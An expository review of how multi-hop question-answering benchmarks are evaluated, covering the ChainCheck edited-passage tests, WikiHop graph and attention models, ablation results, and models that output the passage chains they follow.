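All of these tests change the passages, and a model may detect the change itself. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters in tests where a model scores whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a question. A good model should score a complete set higher than one with a broken chain.

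They broke chains by swapping the bridge entity. An invented example, based on the question of which province Zoo Lake is in, shows the three kinds of passage sets:

| Set | First passage | Second passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | Zoo Lake is in Johannesburg. | Johannesburg is the capital of Gauteng. | Intact |
| B, consistent swap | Zoo Lake is in Durban. | Durban is the capital of Gauteng. | Intact |
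| D, broken by a swap | Zoo Lake is in Johannesburg. | Durban is the capital of Gauteng. | Broken |

Set B contains false information, but a reader who accepts its passages can still connect the lake to Gauteng. In set D, the reader can link the lake to Johannesburg, but the only passage to follow from there is about Durban, so the chain is broken. The design leaves out a fourth set, C, which would have a broken chain and no edits, because breaking a chain requires changing something.

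The usual score in such a test is an *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Here it is the share of questions for which the model scores the complete set higher than the broken one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}(A > D) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \mathbf{1}(s_{A_i} > s_{D_i}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}(s_{A_i} = s_{D_i}) \right]$$

The sum runs over $n$ questions, $s_{A_i}$ and $s_{D_i}$ are the scores for the two sets, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

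Han and colleagues then tested a scorer that has no access to the chain, because it processes each passage separately. It uses a fairly small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to calculate how probable each passage's text is. On 2,214 HotpotQA questions it reached an AUC of 0.997, so it ranked the broken set above the intact one for only about seven of them. The 11 systems they were evaluating, which processed all the passages together, had AUCs from 0.732 to 0.998.

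In the Zoo Lake example, such a scorer would only need to rate "Durban is the capital of Gauteng" as less likely than the original sentence. It could do this without any information that the question is about a lake.

### Separating the chain from the edit

Set B is there to measure how a system reacts to an edit that leaves the chain intact. Han and colleagues calculate two effects:

$$\text{chain effect} = \text{AUC}(B > D) - 0.5 \qquad \text{edit effect} = \text{AUC}(A > B) - 0.5$$

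Sets B and D have the same second passage, so the chain effect depends on whether the first passage agrees with it. In the comparison of A with B, both chains are intact, and a system that cares only about the chain should have no preference. These are the results for three systems on 2,276 HotpotQA questions:

| | AUC (A over D) | Chain effect | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained for this test | 0.998 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
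| Qwen3.8-27B, no extra training | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-4-31B, no extra training | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 |

The trained version of Qwen has an almost perfect AUC, but it reacts to an edit at least as strongly as to a broken chain. Gemma has the lowest AUC of the three and barely reacts to the edit. AUC alone doesn't show how strongly a model reacts to edits.

The comparison is also flawed because B contains two edited passages and D only one. A scorer that penalizes any edit would score D higher, which makes the scorer's chain effect look too small. When Han and colleagues tried a version of D with two edits on questions from MuSiQue, the chain effect of one simple classifier, trained on Qwen's internal states, changed from −0.205 to +0.180.

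A more balanced comparison uses two substitutes, say Durban and Cape Town. In the intact sets, both passages name the same city, and in the broken sets, one names Durban and the other Cape Town. Every edited passage appears equally often in intact and broken sets, so a scorer that judges passages separately and adds up the results gets exactly zero. All 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484 out of a maximum of 0.5, so they were responding to whether the two passages fit together.

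However, a program that checks whether the bridge entity in the first passage matches the title of the second got the maximum score of 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that a high score shows sensitivity to matching names, which is not the same as multi-hop reasoning. By the definition used here, matching names is part of making a hop. But the program is given the two names to compare, and navigation consists largely of working out which names those are.

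### What this means for tests built by editing

A near-perfect score on an edited test does not show that a model follows chains. Han and colleagues recommend that every such test include an edited set with an intact chain, and that the number of edits be kept equal where possible. Invented names can also help, because the model's training data contains nothing about an invented city that would conflict with the edited text.

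Deleting passages can leave surface clues that a set is incomplete. On MuSiQue, a classifier that used only surface features such as word overlap and length reached an AUC of 0.922 when Han and colleagues removed one supporting passage, but only 0.568 when they swapped the bridge entity instead. Trivedi and colleagues' harder version of HotpotQA relies on deletion, so a model might recognize some of its incomplete sets because they have less in common with the question. They kept all the sets the same length, but this doesn't remove differences in relevance.

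Jiang and Bansal's fake passages are probably also a weaker test now than in 2019. Their network had no pretrained language model that could help it recognize a racetrack as an unlikely name for a technology company. A current model could reject the fake passage for that reason and answer "Mumbai" without checking who employed Warrier.

There are several reasons to be careful with ChainCheck's own results:

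- **A detectable edit is not always what a model uses.** The scorer's 0.997 shows that the edits give away the answer. It doesn't show that the other systems relied on them.
- **Some patterns did not hold up.** On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the untrained Qwen model reacted more to the chain than to the edit. On the larger HotpotQA set, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Nobody checked the edited text by hand.** Other language models rated the edited passages as less natural, but there was no human review.
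- **The scores depend on computing details.** Grouping the same inputs differently for processing changed one model's preference between A and D for 17 of the 2,214 questions.

Outsiders also can't check the most striking result, the 0.997 on HotpotQA, because the questions used for it and the trained models are private. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions are public, as is a program for calculating the scores.

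## What comparing model designs on WikiHop shows

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built neural networks for WikiHop, most of which had a special way of passing information between passages. Their scores can be used to test whether the dataset's questions require a reader to combine passages. If they do, a network that can combine passages should clearly beat an otherwise identical one that can't.

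Few published comparisons are that well controlled. The best score rose from 42.9% to 81.9% in about two years, but the networks also differed in how they handled the candidates, how much other text they were trained on, and whether the score came from one network or several combined.

### The scores

Coref-GRU was the earliest of these networks. In the summer of 2018, two groups turned the passages into a graph. De Cao and colleagues built Entity-GCN, and Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) built MHQA-GRN (*Exploring Graph-structured Passage Representation for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension with Graph Neural Networks*). Tu, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed with HDE, whose graph also represents whole passages (*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs*). Tang, Shen and colleagues (2020) added bridge entities (*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension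 across Documents with Path-based Graph Convolutional Network*).

Other networks had no such graph and relied on *attention*, a mechanism that calculates how much weight to give other words when processing each word. They include CFC, whose errors Zhong and colleagues examined, and DynSAN, which uses attention within and across passages. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) introduced Longformer, a language model that can apply attention to long texts.

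The table shows accuracy on WikiHop's full test set:

| Model | Date | Main mechanism | One network | Several combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 2018 | Passages joined into one text | 42.9% | – |
| Coref-GRU | 2018 | Links between mentions | 59.3% | – |
| Entity-GCN | August 2018 | Graph | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| MHQA-GRN | September 2018 | Graph | 65.4% | – |
| CFC | January 2019 | Attention | 70.6% | – |
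| HDE | May 2019 | Graph | 70.9% | 74.3% |
| DynSAN | 2019 | Attention | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Path-based GCN | 2020 | Graph | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| Longformer-large | May 2020 | Attention | 81.9% | – |

Two relatives of Longformer, *ETC* (2020) and *Big Bird* (2020), also set records on WikiHop. *RealFormer* (2020) led the leaderboard in June 2021 with 84.4%, 2.1 points above the previous best, and this appears to be the last reported record. RealFormer is a general modification of attention-based models and is not specific to multi-hop reading. When its developers added it to ETC, the development score rose only from 78.9% to 79.2%, which is within the variation between training runs.

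Most of the early rise in scores had little to do with connecting passages either. BiDAF isn't given the candidate answers, and De Cao and colleagues note that memory limits forced Welbl and colleagues to use a very small version of it. Song and colleagues' simplest network has no graph, but it scores each candidate as a unit. It got 61.0% on the development set, compared with 43.8% for BiDAF in experiments by Sugawara and colleagues.

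The ranking doesn't show that graphs were better than attention. CFC beat Entity-GCN by three points within months, and DynSAN scored slightly higher than HDE when both were single networks. To measure what a graph contributes, researchers have to remove it from a network and keep the rest unchanged.

### How Entity-GCN works

GCN stands for *graph convolutional network*, a neural network that repeatedly updates each node of a graph with information from its neighbors. In Entity-GCN, each node is a mention of the question's subject or of a candidate answer. One program finds every place where the passages name them, and a second adds pronouns and descriptions that refer to them. Each mention gets its own node, so a candidate country named in three passages has at least three nodes.

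Four types of edges connect the nodes:

- **DOC-BASED** edges link mentions in the same passage.
- **MATCH** edges link mentions with identical wording, in the same passage or in different ones.
- **COREF** edges link mentions that the second program believes refer to the same thing, such as "Mumbai" and "it".
- **COMPLEMENT** edges link every pair of nodes that has no other edge.

Each mention starts as a vector from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence. De Cao and colleagues kept ELMo *frozen*, so training on WikiHop did not change it. A small network combines the mention's vector with the query to produce the node's starting state, $h_i^{(0)}$.

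The nodes then update their states in rounds. In round $\ell$, node $i$ first collects a message:

$$u_i^{(\ell)} = f_s(h_i^{(\ell)}) + \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} \sum_{r \in R_{ij}} f_r(h_j^{(\ell)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbors, and $R_{ij}$ is the set of edge types connecting nodes $i$ and $j$. The learned function $f_s$ transforms node $i$'s own state. Each edge type $r$ has its own learned function $f_r$, so information from a node in the same passage can have a different effect from information from a node with a matching name.

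A *gate* then determines how much of the message to use:

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(f_a([u_i^{(\ell)}, h_i^{(\ell)}])\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tanh(u_i^{(\ell)}) \odot a_i^{(\ell)} + h_i^{(\ell)} \odot (1 - a_i^{(\ell)})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The new message replaces the node's old state where the gate is near 1, and the node keeps its old state where the gate is near 0.

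The network uses three rounds, with the same functions in each. More rounds made training slower without improving accuracy. After the last round $L$, the network scores every mention against the query vector $q$, and each candidate gets the score of its best mention:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\Big(\max_{i \in M_c} f_o([q, h_i^{(L)}])\Big)$$

$M_c$ is the set of candidate $c$'s mentions. Because the formula takes the maximum over these mentions, one convincing mention is enough. In the gardens question, India's mention in the Arabian Sea passage may score no higher than Pakistan's, but the model can still choose India because of its mention in the Mumbai passage.

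### Two rounds on the Thorildsplan question

De Cao and colleagues illustrate the task with a question about which country Thorildsplan is in. One passage describes Thorildsplan as a small park in Stockholm, and another describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. The candidate answers include Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Italy.

Suppose for now that Stockholm is also in the graph. Four relevant nodes then form a chain. A DOC-BASED edge joins Thorildsplan to Stockholm in the park's passage, a MATCH edge joins the two mentions of Stockholm, and another DOC-BASED edge joins the second mention to Sweden in the city's passage.

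The information is easier to follow in a simplified version of the model, where each node has a single number, instead of a vector, for how much it reflects the park's passage. This version leaves out the gate, the learned functions and the COMPLEMENT edges, so each round adds the average of a node's neighbors to its own number. The two nodes in the park's passage start at 1 because their ELMo vectors already reflect the sentence they are in.

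| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorildsplan | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stockholm (park's passage) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Stockholm (city's passage) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first round, information about the park moves from one passage to the other through the name Stockholm. The city passage's Stockholm node has neighbors with the numbers 1 and 0, so it gains 0.5. In the second round, that information reaches Sweden. A mention of Denmark with no link to these nodes would stay at 0, so the network could use the difference to rank Sweden above Denmark.

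The real graph, however, probably has no node for Stockholm, because only the subject and the candidates become nodes, and the candidates for this question are countries. Thorildsplan and Sweden are then joined only by a COMPLEMENT edge, since they appear in different passages under different names. The network can still connect them, because ELMo's vector for each should contain some trace of the nearby word "Stockholm", but it must find this match in the vectors rather than follow a path through Stockholm.

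COMPLEMENT edges also make every node a neighbor of every other node. De Cao and colleagues call each round of message passing a "hop", but one round can carry information from any mention to any other, however many passages the intended chain has.

Tang and colleagues criticized graphs like this one for leaving out bridge entities. Their program finds names and noun phrases in the same sentence as the subject, then adds to the graph any that share a sentence with a candidate in another passage. Adding these entities raised accuracy on the development set from 69.1% to 70.8%.

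The main example is a question about where Alexander John Ellis died. One passage reports that he was buried in Kensal Green Cemetery, and another places the cemetery partly in Kensington, the answer marked correct. The added node completes the path between the question and this answer, but the path doesn't support the answer, because where someone is buried doesn't establish where they died.

### What the graph adds

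De Cao and colleagues removed parts of Entity-GCN and trained it again. These are the development scores:

| Version | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks combined | 68.5% | 71.6% |
| One network | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| No graph | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| All edges of the same type | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Network predicts its own edges | 61.5% | 56.4% |
| No DOC-BASED edges | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| No MATCH edges | 64.3% | 67.4% |
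| No COMPLEMENT edges | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Context-free word vectors, with graph | 59.2% | 11.1% |
| Context-free word vectors, no graph | 51.2% | 11.6% |

"Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks" concludes that WikiHop "genuinely requires multihop inference" because its best model beat the version without a graph by 6.1 points on unmasked questions and 8.4 points on masked ones. But the best model combines five networks, while the version without a graph is a single network. Between single networks, the graph adds 2.7 points on unmasked questions and 7.2 on masked ones. Combining five networks added 3.4 points on unmasked questions, more than the graph did.

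The graph raised accuracy by 2.7 points, equivalent to about 7% of the questions that the network got wrong without it. If WikiHop's questions generally required hops between passages, removing the network's only mechanism for making those hops should have lowered accuracy far more.

The masked result is better evidence for combining passages, because the network can't use what it has learned about the names. The graph reduces errors by about 20% there, but part of this larger gain comes from better edges. The masking program used Wikipedia's links, so "US" and "United States" get the same placeholder and Entity-GCN can match them, which it often can't do in the unmasked version. Consistent with this, removing MATCH edges lowered the score by 3.0 points on masked questions and 0.8 on unmasked ones.

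Removing DOC-BASED edges hurt performance more than removing MATCH edges in both versions, even though DOC-BASED edges only connect mentions within the same passage. This doesn't rule out multi-hop reasoning, because a chain between passages can need both types, as in the Thorildsplan example. But edges within a passage could also help in other ways. For instance, a network might learn that a country listed with three other candidates is less likely to be the answer than one that appears alone.

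The most revealing versions use GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. With these vectors, the network can detect that Stockholm and Sweden appear in the same passage, but not that one is the capital of the other. De Cao and colleagues describe this as answering without reading the context.

On unmasked questions, this version still scored 59.2%, about the same as the 59.7% that Chen and Durrett's model got without any passages. The graph added 8.0 points to its score, almost three times as much as it added for the version with ELMo. A network can therefore gain a lot from a graph even when it can't determine how the things in it are related, probably by combining clues from the names with information about which names appear together.

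On masked questions, the version with context-free vectors scored no better than chance, with or without the graph. So the pattern of edges alone was not enough to identify the answer.

### The same comparison for other networks

Similar comparisons exist for the other networks that pass information along links. All the scores are for unmasked development questions:

| Network | What the comparison removes | Without it | With it | Gain |
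|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coref-GRU | Links between mentions | 54.9% | 56.0% | 1.1 |
| MHQA-GRN | Graph | 61.0% | 62.8% | 1.8 |
| Entity-GCN | Graph | 62.4% | 65.1% | 2.7 |
| HDE | Graph | 65.5% | 68.1% | 2.6 |
| Path-based GCN | Bridge entities only | 69.1% | 70.8% | 1.7 |

Scores improve consistently, but always by a small amount. The improvement could come from at most a few hundred questions that depend on the links, or from the more general benefits that Entity-GCN got even without reading the context.

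Song and colleagues checked whether their graph helps more on questions that need its extra links. They selected questions in which the graph connects the subject to the answer in at most three steps, but coreference links alone don't connect them at all. On these questions, their model, MHQA-GRN, beat a network that uses only coreference links by 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 points on the whole development set.

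Tu and colleagues instead used the crowd workers' labels. They tested HDE with and without its graph on questions that, according to the labels, need one document or several:

| | Questions | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document is enough | 2,069 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Several documents needed | 2,601 | 67.0% | 71.0% |

The gain was 4.0 points on questions where readers needed several documents and 1.1 points where they didn't. This difference is the best evidence from any of the graph networks that passing information between passages helps with multi-document questions.

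Without the graph, the network scores each mention of a candidate using the question and the passage it appears in, and cannot carry information between passages. The middle column shows that it still answered 67.0% of the multi-document questions correctly, about the same as for the others, so most of these questions don't need the graph, although it helps.

The two groups also probably include many mislabeled questions whose chains don't support the answer. Tu and colleagues describe both groups as questions whose answers follow from the text, and together the groups contain about 91% of the development set. By majority vote, however, crowd workers judged that the fact followed for only a little over half of all questions.

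### Passing the human score

On May 30, 2019, HDE led the leaderboard with 74.3%, 0.2 points above the human score of 74.1%. Tu and colleagues reported this as surpassing human performance.

A lead of 0.2 points equals about five of the 2,451 test questions, far less than the human score's margin of error. The winning entry took a majority vote among 15 networks with different settings. A single HDE network scored 70.9%.

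Voting cancels out some of the networks' individual errors, but it doesn't give any of them a new way to connect passages. It added 3.4 points to HDE, 3.6 to Entity-GCN and 5.8 to the network by Tang and colleagues, whose ensemble passed the human score by 4.2 points. Each gain was larger than the model's drop on the development set when the part of its graph being tested was removed.

Even a larger lead would not show better reading, because scores above the human one may come from learning the habits of WikiHop's labels.

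### Reading all the passages at once

Longformer had a simpler design than the graph networks and did much better. Earlier language models such as BERT could take in only 512 tokens at a time, because ordinary attention compares every token with every other. For 4,096 tokens, that would take almost 17 million comparisons in each layer. Longformer compares each token only with those in a window of 512 around it, which reduces the number to about two million.

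If each token attended only to a window of nearby tokens, distant passages could not exchange information directly. Longformer therefore gives *global attention* to the question and candidate tokens, which lets them exchange information with every token in the text. Information can pass from the gardens passage to a question token in one layer, and from there to the Mumbai passage in the next.

For WikiHop, Beltagy and colleagues simply joined the question, candidates and passages into one sequence. They tested the smaller version of the model on the development set:

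| Version | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer-base, 4,096 tokens | 73.8% | |
| 2,048 tokens | 73.1% | −0.7 |
| 512 tokens, ordinary attention | 71.7% | −2.1 |
| No separate weights for global attention | 72.2% | −1.6 |
| No separate weights and no global attention | 65.5% | −8.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, 512 tokens | 72.4% | −1.4 |

The 2.1-point loss at 512 tokens is the closest measure here of how much it helps to have all the passages together. This version has the same configuration as the RoBERTa baseline, which still reads all the text, but in separate segments, each with the question attached, and combines the results only at the end.

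An average WikiHop question has about 1,400 tokens of passages, which take up at least three segments. Since the passages are in random order, two given passages then fall in the same segment less than a third of the time. The gold chain would usually be split up, yet the model lost only about two points. Training the full version for 15 passes through the data instead of five added 1.2 points, more than half the size of that loss.

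The 8.3-point drop is weaker evidence for combining passages than it appears, because it has a simpler explanation. Without global attention, most of the text is too far from the question for the model to compare the two directly, and even a model that judges each passage separately needs the question. RoBERTa, which has no global attention but gets a copy of the question with every segment, scored 72.4%.

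RoBERTa also scored higher than any single graph network in the earlier tables, the best of which got 70.8% on the development set. So a general language model that processes WikiHop in pieces did better than networks designed specifically to connect passages. RoBERTa had been trained on far more text before it was trained on WikiHop, and all its weights could be adapted to the task. This makes it better at recognizing an answer from the surrounding words, and it may also have already stored some of the facts.

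Beltagy and colleagues, by contrast, attribute Longformer's larger gain on WikiHop to reasoning over the entire context. Longformer beat RoBERTa by 2.6 points on WikiHop after longer training, but by only 0.9 on HotpotQA. They suggest that HotpotQA's labels for the supporting sentences make it easier for a model to find the relevant text and then concentrate on it. They may be right, but 2.6 points is about the same gain as adding a graph gives.

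### Can attention replace the graph?

While the scores on WikiHop were rising, researchers disagreed about whether graphs were necessary at all. Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, argue that they are not, because a graph only restricts what attention can already do. In a graph with attention, node $i$ gives node $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(\beta_{ik})}$$

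where $\beta_{ij}$ is a learned score for how relevant node $j$ is. The sum covers only $N_i$, the neighbors of node $i$. If every node is a neighbor of every other, this becomes ordinary *self-attention*, in which anything can draw on anything else. The graph is then just advance information about which weights should be zero, and a model with enough training might learn that by itself.

They tested this on HotpotQA with a network that adds a graph of entities to RoBERTa. The scores are joint F1, which covers both the answer and the supporting sentences:

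| | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa adapted to the task | 73.93 | 73.78 |
| RoBERTa frozen | 63.75 | 59.76 |

The graph added four points when RoBERTa was frozen but almost nothing when RoBERTa was fine-tuned. Replacing the graph in the frozen version with two ordinary attention layers gave a score of 63.82, so those layers provided the same benefit without any information about entities.

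This could explain some of the WikiHop results. Entity-GCN used a frozen language model and HDE used none, and a graph helps most under those conditions. But Shao and colleagues did not test WikiHop, and their setup left less to search through because a separate model first cut HotpotQA's ten paragraphs to at most three. WikiHop has about 14 passages per question.

*Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) reports the opposite result on HotpotQA, a gain of 2.81 points in joint F1 from adding a graph to RoBERTa. That graph connects the question to paragraphs and the paragraphs to their sentences, but doesn't yet include entities, so the gain can't come from following a bridge entity. The graph may instead help the model pick out the supporting sentences, which count toward joint F1.

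A model without a graph beat that network in *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021), with a joint F1 of 75.45 against 74.21. The model was built mainly around better paragraph selection, and adding an entity graph made it slightly worse. One of its components comes close to explicit navigation, since it uses the paragraph that looks most relevant as a new question to rescore the others. The basic selector picked exactly the right two paragraphs for 93.4% of questions with this component and 92.7% without it.

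Graph-based and attention-based designs also overlap. For WikiHop, one version of *Big Bird* gives each candidate a token with global attention and marks the links between candidates and their mentions, much as a graph would. This version did only slightly better than one without the links.

When Shao and colleagues removed the graph, RoBERTa could still connect the paragraphs through its own attention. The dispute is therefore about how a model should pass information between passages, and its outcome can't show whether a question requires the model to do so. Models that output the path they followed provide more direct evidence, because researchers can check the path as well as the answer.

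## Models that must show which passages they followed

An answer score can't show which route a model took, because different routes can lead to the same answer. In the Zoo Lake question, a model can reach Gauteng through Johannesburg, by the weaker path through South Africa, or by a lucky guess, and it earns the same point each way. Graph networks don't reveal the route either, because they pass information along many links at once and output only a candidate answer. Some researchers therefore built models that also output the passages or sentences they selected on the way to the answer.

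To score the chain of passages a model followed, researchers need a labelled chain to compare it with, but WikiHop doesn't label the relevant passages. Wang and colleagues noted in 2019 that no multi-hop dataset had labelled chains. HotpotQA came close, but it marks only the supporting passages, not their order or the entity that links them. Wang and colleagues suggested keeping the existing training data, despite its biases, and labelling chains by hand for a small evaluation set.

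A question can have several valid chains of supporting sentences, so a test that recognized only one would mark the others wrong. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, had crowd workers judge up to ten two-sentence chains for each of 9,980 science questions. For the question of what can cause a forest fire, with the answer static electricity, one valid chain is that static electricity can cause sparks and sparks can start a forest fire. By majority vote, the workers accepted about 26% of the 98,780 chains, an average of 2.6 per question. The workers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.37, not much higher than for the WikiHop annotations.

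### Rewarding a model for reaching the answer

In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension via Deep Reinforcement Learning based Document Traversal*, Long, Mason and colleagues (2019) trained a model without labelled routes through the documents. They turned each WikiHop question into a sequence of decisions and used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

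The program first turns the passages into a graph with sentences as nodes. Within a passage, links run from a sentence to later ones that refer to the same thing, for example from a sentence about a dog to one that calls it "he". Other links connect sentences that name the same entity, which lets the model move between passages. These links lead to the start of a group of connected sentences, so the model doesn't arrive in the middle of an explanation.

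At step $t$, the model's input is

$$x_t = \{q;\; c_1, \ldots, c_t;\; o_1, \ldots, o_\ell\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $c_1, \ldots, c_t$ are the sentences visited so far and $o_1, \ldots, o_\ell$ are the sentences it can go to next. A small neural network, the *policy*, picks one of these options. Its choice can depend on everything it has visited, so this is navigation in the sense used here. The reward is 1 for reaching a sentence that contains the answer, −0.1 for choosing an option that doesn't exist, and 0 otherwise. A second network, the reader, then receives only the selected sentences and copies an answer out of them. Long and colleagues removed the list of candidates.

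The Zoo Lake question comes with about 100 sentences, four of which are considered necessary. The passage about the lake places it in Johannesburg. That name links to the Johannesburg passage, which describes the city as the provincial capital of Gauteng. The policy has now reached the answer and receives its reward.

The table shows how accurate the same reader was with different input:

| What the reader received | Accuracy |
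|---|---|
| Sentences on the learned route | 65.1% |
| All passages | 44.1% |
| A random walk through the same graph | 33.8% |
| A learned route with every sentence linked to every other | 33.5% |
| Text chosen by BM25 | 13.8% |
| A learned route without links between passages | 3.2% |

BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by how well their words match a query, did badly because WikiHop is designed to separate the answer from the words of the question. Five passages chosen by BM25 contained the answer for 20.1% of questions, hardly more than five random passages (18.3%), while the learned route contained it for 72.1%. The gap between BM25 and the learned route therefore mainly confirms that keyword search is a poor method for WikiHop.

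The 21-point gain over reading all the passages is more meaningful, but a short route also leaves out most of the rival answers. The reader could be right only when the route contained the answer, and it was right in about 90% of those cases (65.1 out of 72.1). In most cases, then, the policy's choice of route largely determined the answer.

The reward does not depend on whether the path is valid. If the policy takes the weaker path from Zoo Lake through South Africa to Gauteng, it earns the same reward of 1. Long and colleagues discount the reward by 0.5% for each additional step, but this favors shorter paths whether or not they are valid.

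Training probably discourages bad routes indirectly, because over thousands of questions, going from a lake to its city should reach the right province more often than going to its country. But the policy could also learn to move to any sentence that resembles those with answers, such as one about a provincial capital. BiDAF did almost as well on WikiHop without the question's subject, so the dataset clearly contains cues of that kind. The 72.1% measures how often the route reaches the answer, and some of those routes may not support the answer.

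### Imitating chains made by a program

Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, trained a model on complete chains of sentences that a program generated with simple rules. The program links two sentences if they share a named entity or belong to the same paragraph. It ignores entities that occur more than five times, because a name like "United States" can appear in otherwise unrelated sentences. It then finds every chain from the question to a sentence containing the answer and, for WikiHop, keeps the shortest.

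An extractor learns to reproduce these chains without access to the answer or the links. It reads the text with BERT and picks one sentence at a time, with probability

$$P(c_t = i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1}, s)$$

where $s$ stands for all the sentences and $c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1}$ are those it has already picked. The system keeps the five most probable chains, and a second BERT model chooses a candidate after reading up to five sentences from them.

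The system scored 76.5% on WikiHop's test set, about five points above the best earlier network in the comparison and slightly above the human annotator's 74%. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier networks did not use BERT, which may account for much of the gain. On the development set the system scored about 72%, the same as a RoBERTa baseline that Beltagy and colleagues later tested without extracting chains.

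A better test of the chains is a version that Chen and colleagues trained to select each sentence independently, while keeping the same number of sentences. It answered 72.1% of the development questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for the version that builds chains. Choosing each sentence based on the previous ones therefore led to about 15 more correct answers out of 5,129. The gain was larger on HotpotQA, at 1.4 points in F1, and 1.7 points on a harder subset. Chen and colleagues suggest that WikiHop's questions and answer options are so closely correlated that the quality of the evidence matters less.

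They also asked people to use the chains, though only for 50 HotpotQA questions and none from WikiHop. Three crowd workers answered each question from the program's shortest chain, from the extractor's chain or from the sentences that HotpotQA's own annotators had marked. The averages below combine the F1 scores reported for each level of confidence:

| Evidence | Workers "quite confident" | Average F1 |
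|---|---|---|
| Program's chain | 34 of 50 | 75.1 |
| Extractor's chain | 37 of 50 | 75.0 |
| Sentences marked by annotators | 33 of 50 | 75.2 |

People did equally well with all three sets of evidence. However, Chen and colleagues counted only the best of the three workers' answers, which hides cases where the evidence misled the other two. The program's shortest chains averaged just 1.6 sentences, so many were a single sentence. If a person can answer from that sentence, it contains enough to identify the answer, but the person hasn't followed a chain to find it.

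### Comparing a model's routes with human ones

Jiang and colleagues did compare routes on WikiHop with ones that people had chosen. Their network is called EPAr, short for "Explore-Propose-Assemble reader", and works in three stages:

1. **Explore.** The network picks passages one at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. If $m$ is the memory and $p_i$ represents passage $i$, the probability of picking that passage is proportional to $\exp(p_i^{\top} W m)$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. Each passage changes the memory and therefore the next choice. Repeating the process produces a tree of routes.
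2. **Propose.** For each route, the network proposes an answer from the last passage, taking the earlier ones into account.
3. **Assemble.** The network takes a sentence containing the proposed answer from each route, joins these sentences and chooses the final answer from them.

For the Polsterberg Pumphouse question, the tree starts with the passage about the pumphouse and branches to three others. Different branches lead to different answers, including Upper Harz and Lower Saxony, and the last stage correctly selects Lower Saxony.

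In training, the explorer gets labels for only the first and last passages. The first is the passage that best matches the subject's name, and the last is chosen at random from those that contain the answer.

EPAr answered 69.1% of the test questions correctly and, as mentioned earlier, 73.5% of the development questions labelled as answerable and as needing several documents. To see how much the explorer contributed, Jiang and colleagues removed it from a smaller version of the network:

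| | Answerable, several documents | Answerable, one document | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explorer | 68.7% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| With the explorer | 69.4% | 70.6% | 64.7% |

The explorer added 0.7 points on questions that need several documents and 3.6 points on those that need only one. If it helped mainly by following chains, the gain should be larger on the questions that need several documents. Part of the explanation may be that the version without the explorer already makes a crude hop, using keywords to find the subject's passage and then ranking the other passages by their similarity to it. The labels that separate the two groups of questions are also unreliable, so the difference in gains may not mean much.

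For the comparison with human routes, annotators took about 100 of the answerable multi-document questions and marked small sets of passages from which they could work out the answer. The table shows how often a method's routes included one that the annotators had marked:

| | First route | Any of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| Two-step keyword search | 42.9% | 82.7% |
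| Explorer alone | 38.8% | 83.7% |
| Keyword search and explorer | 44.9% | 90.8% |

Five random routes succeed half the time, which makes the 90.8% less impressive. The system's first choice matched a human route in fewer than half of the questions, and keyword search alone did nearly as well. (All the percentages are consistent with a set of 98 questions, which would make the difference 44 questions against 42.) Still, the full system finds a route that people would accept far more often than chance.

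The last stage combines sentences from all the routes, so it remains unclear which one produced the answer. When Jiang and colleagues had the smaller network answer from its first route only, its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 59.9%. The tree therefore usually contains a sensible route, but the answer may have come from another route.

### Hand-labelled chains in MedHop

In *Learning to Recover Reasoning Chains for Multi-Hop Question Answering via Cooperative Games*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2020) labeled chains for part of MedHop's development set. Each chain has three abstracts. The first mentions the drug in the question, the last mentions the answer, and neighboring abstracts share a protein. Annotators marked a chain as correct if its abstracts describe every drug-protein and protein-protein interaction along it. Even a chain marked correct may be unrelated to why the two drugs interact.

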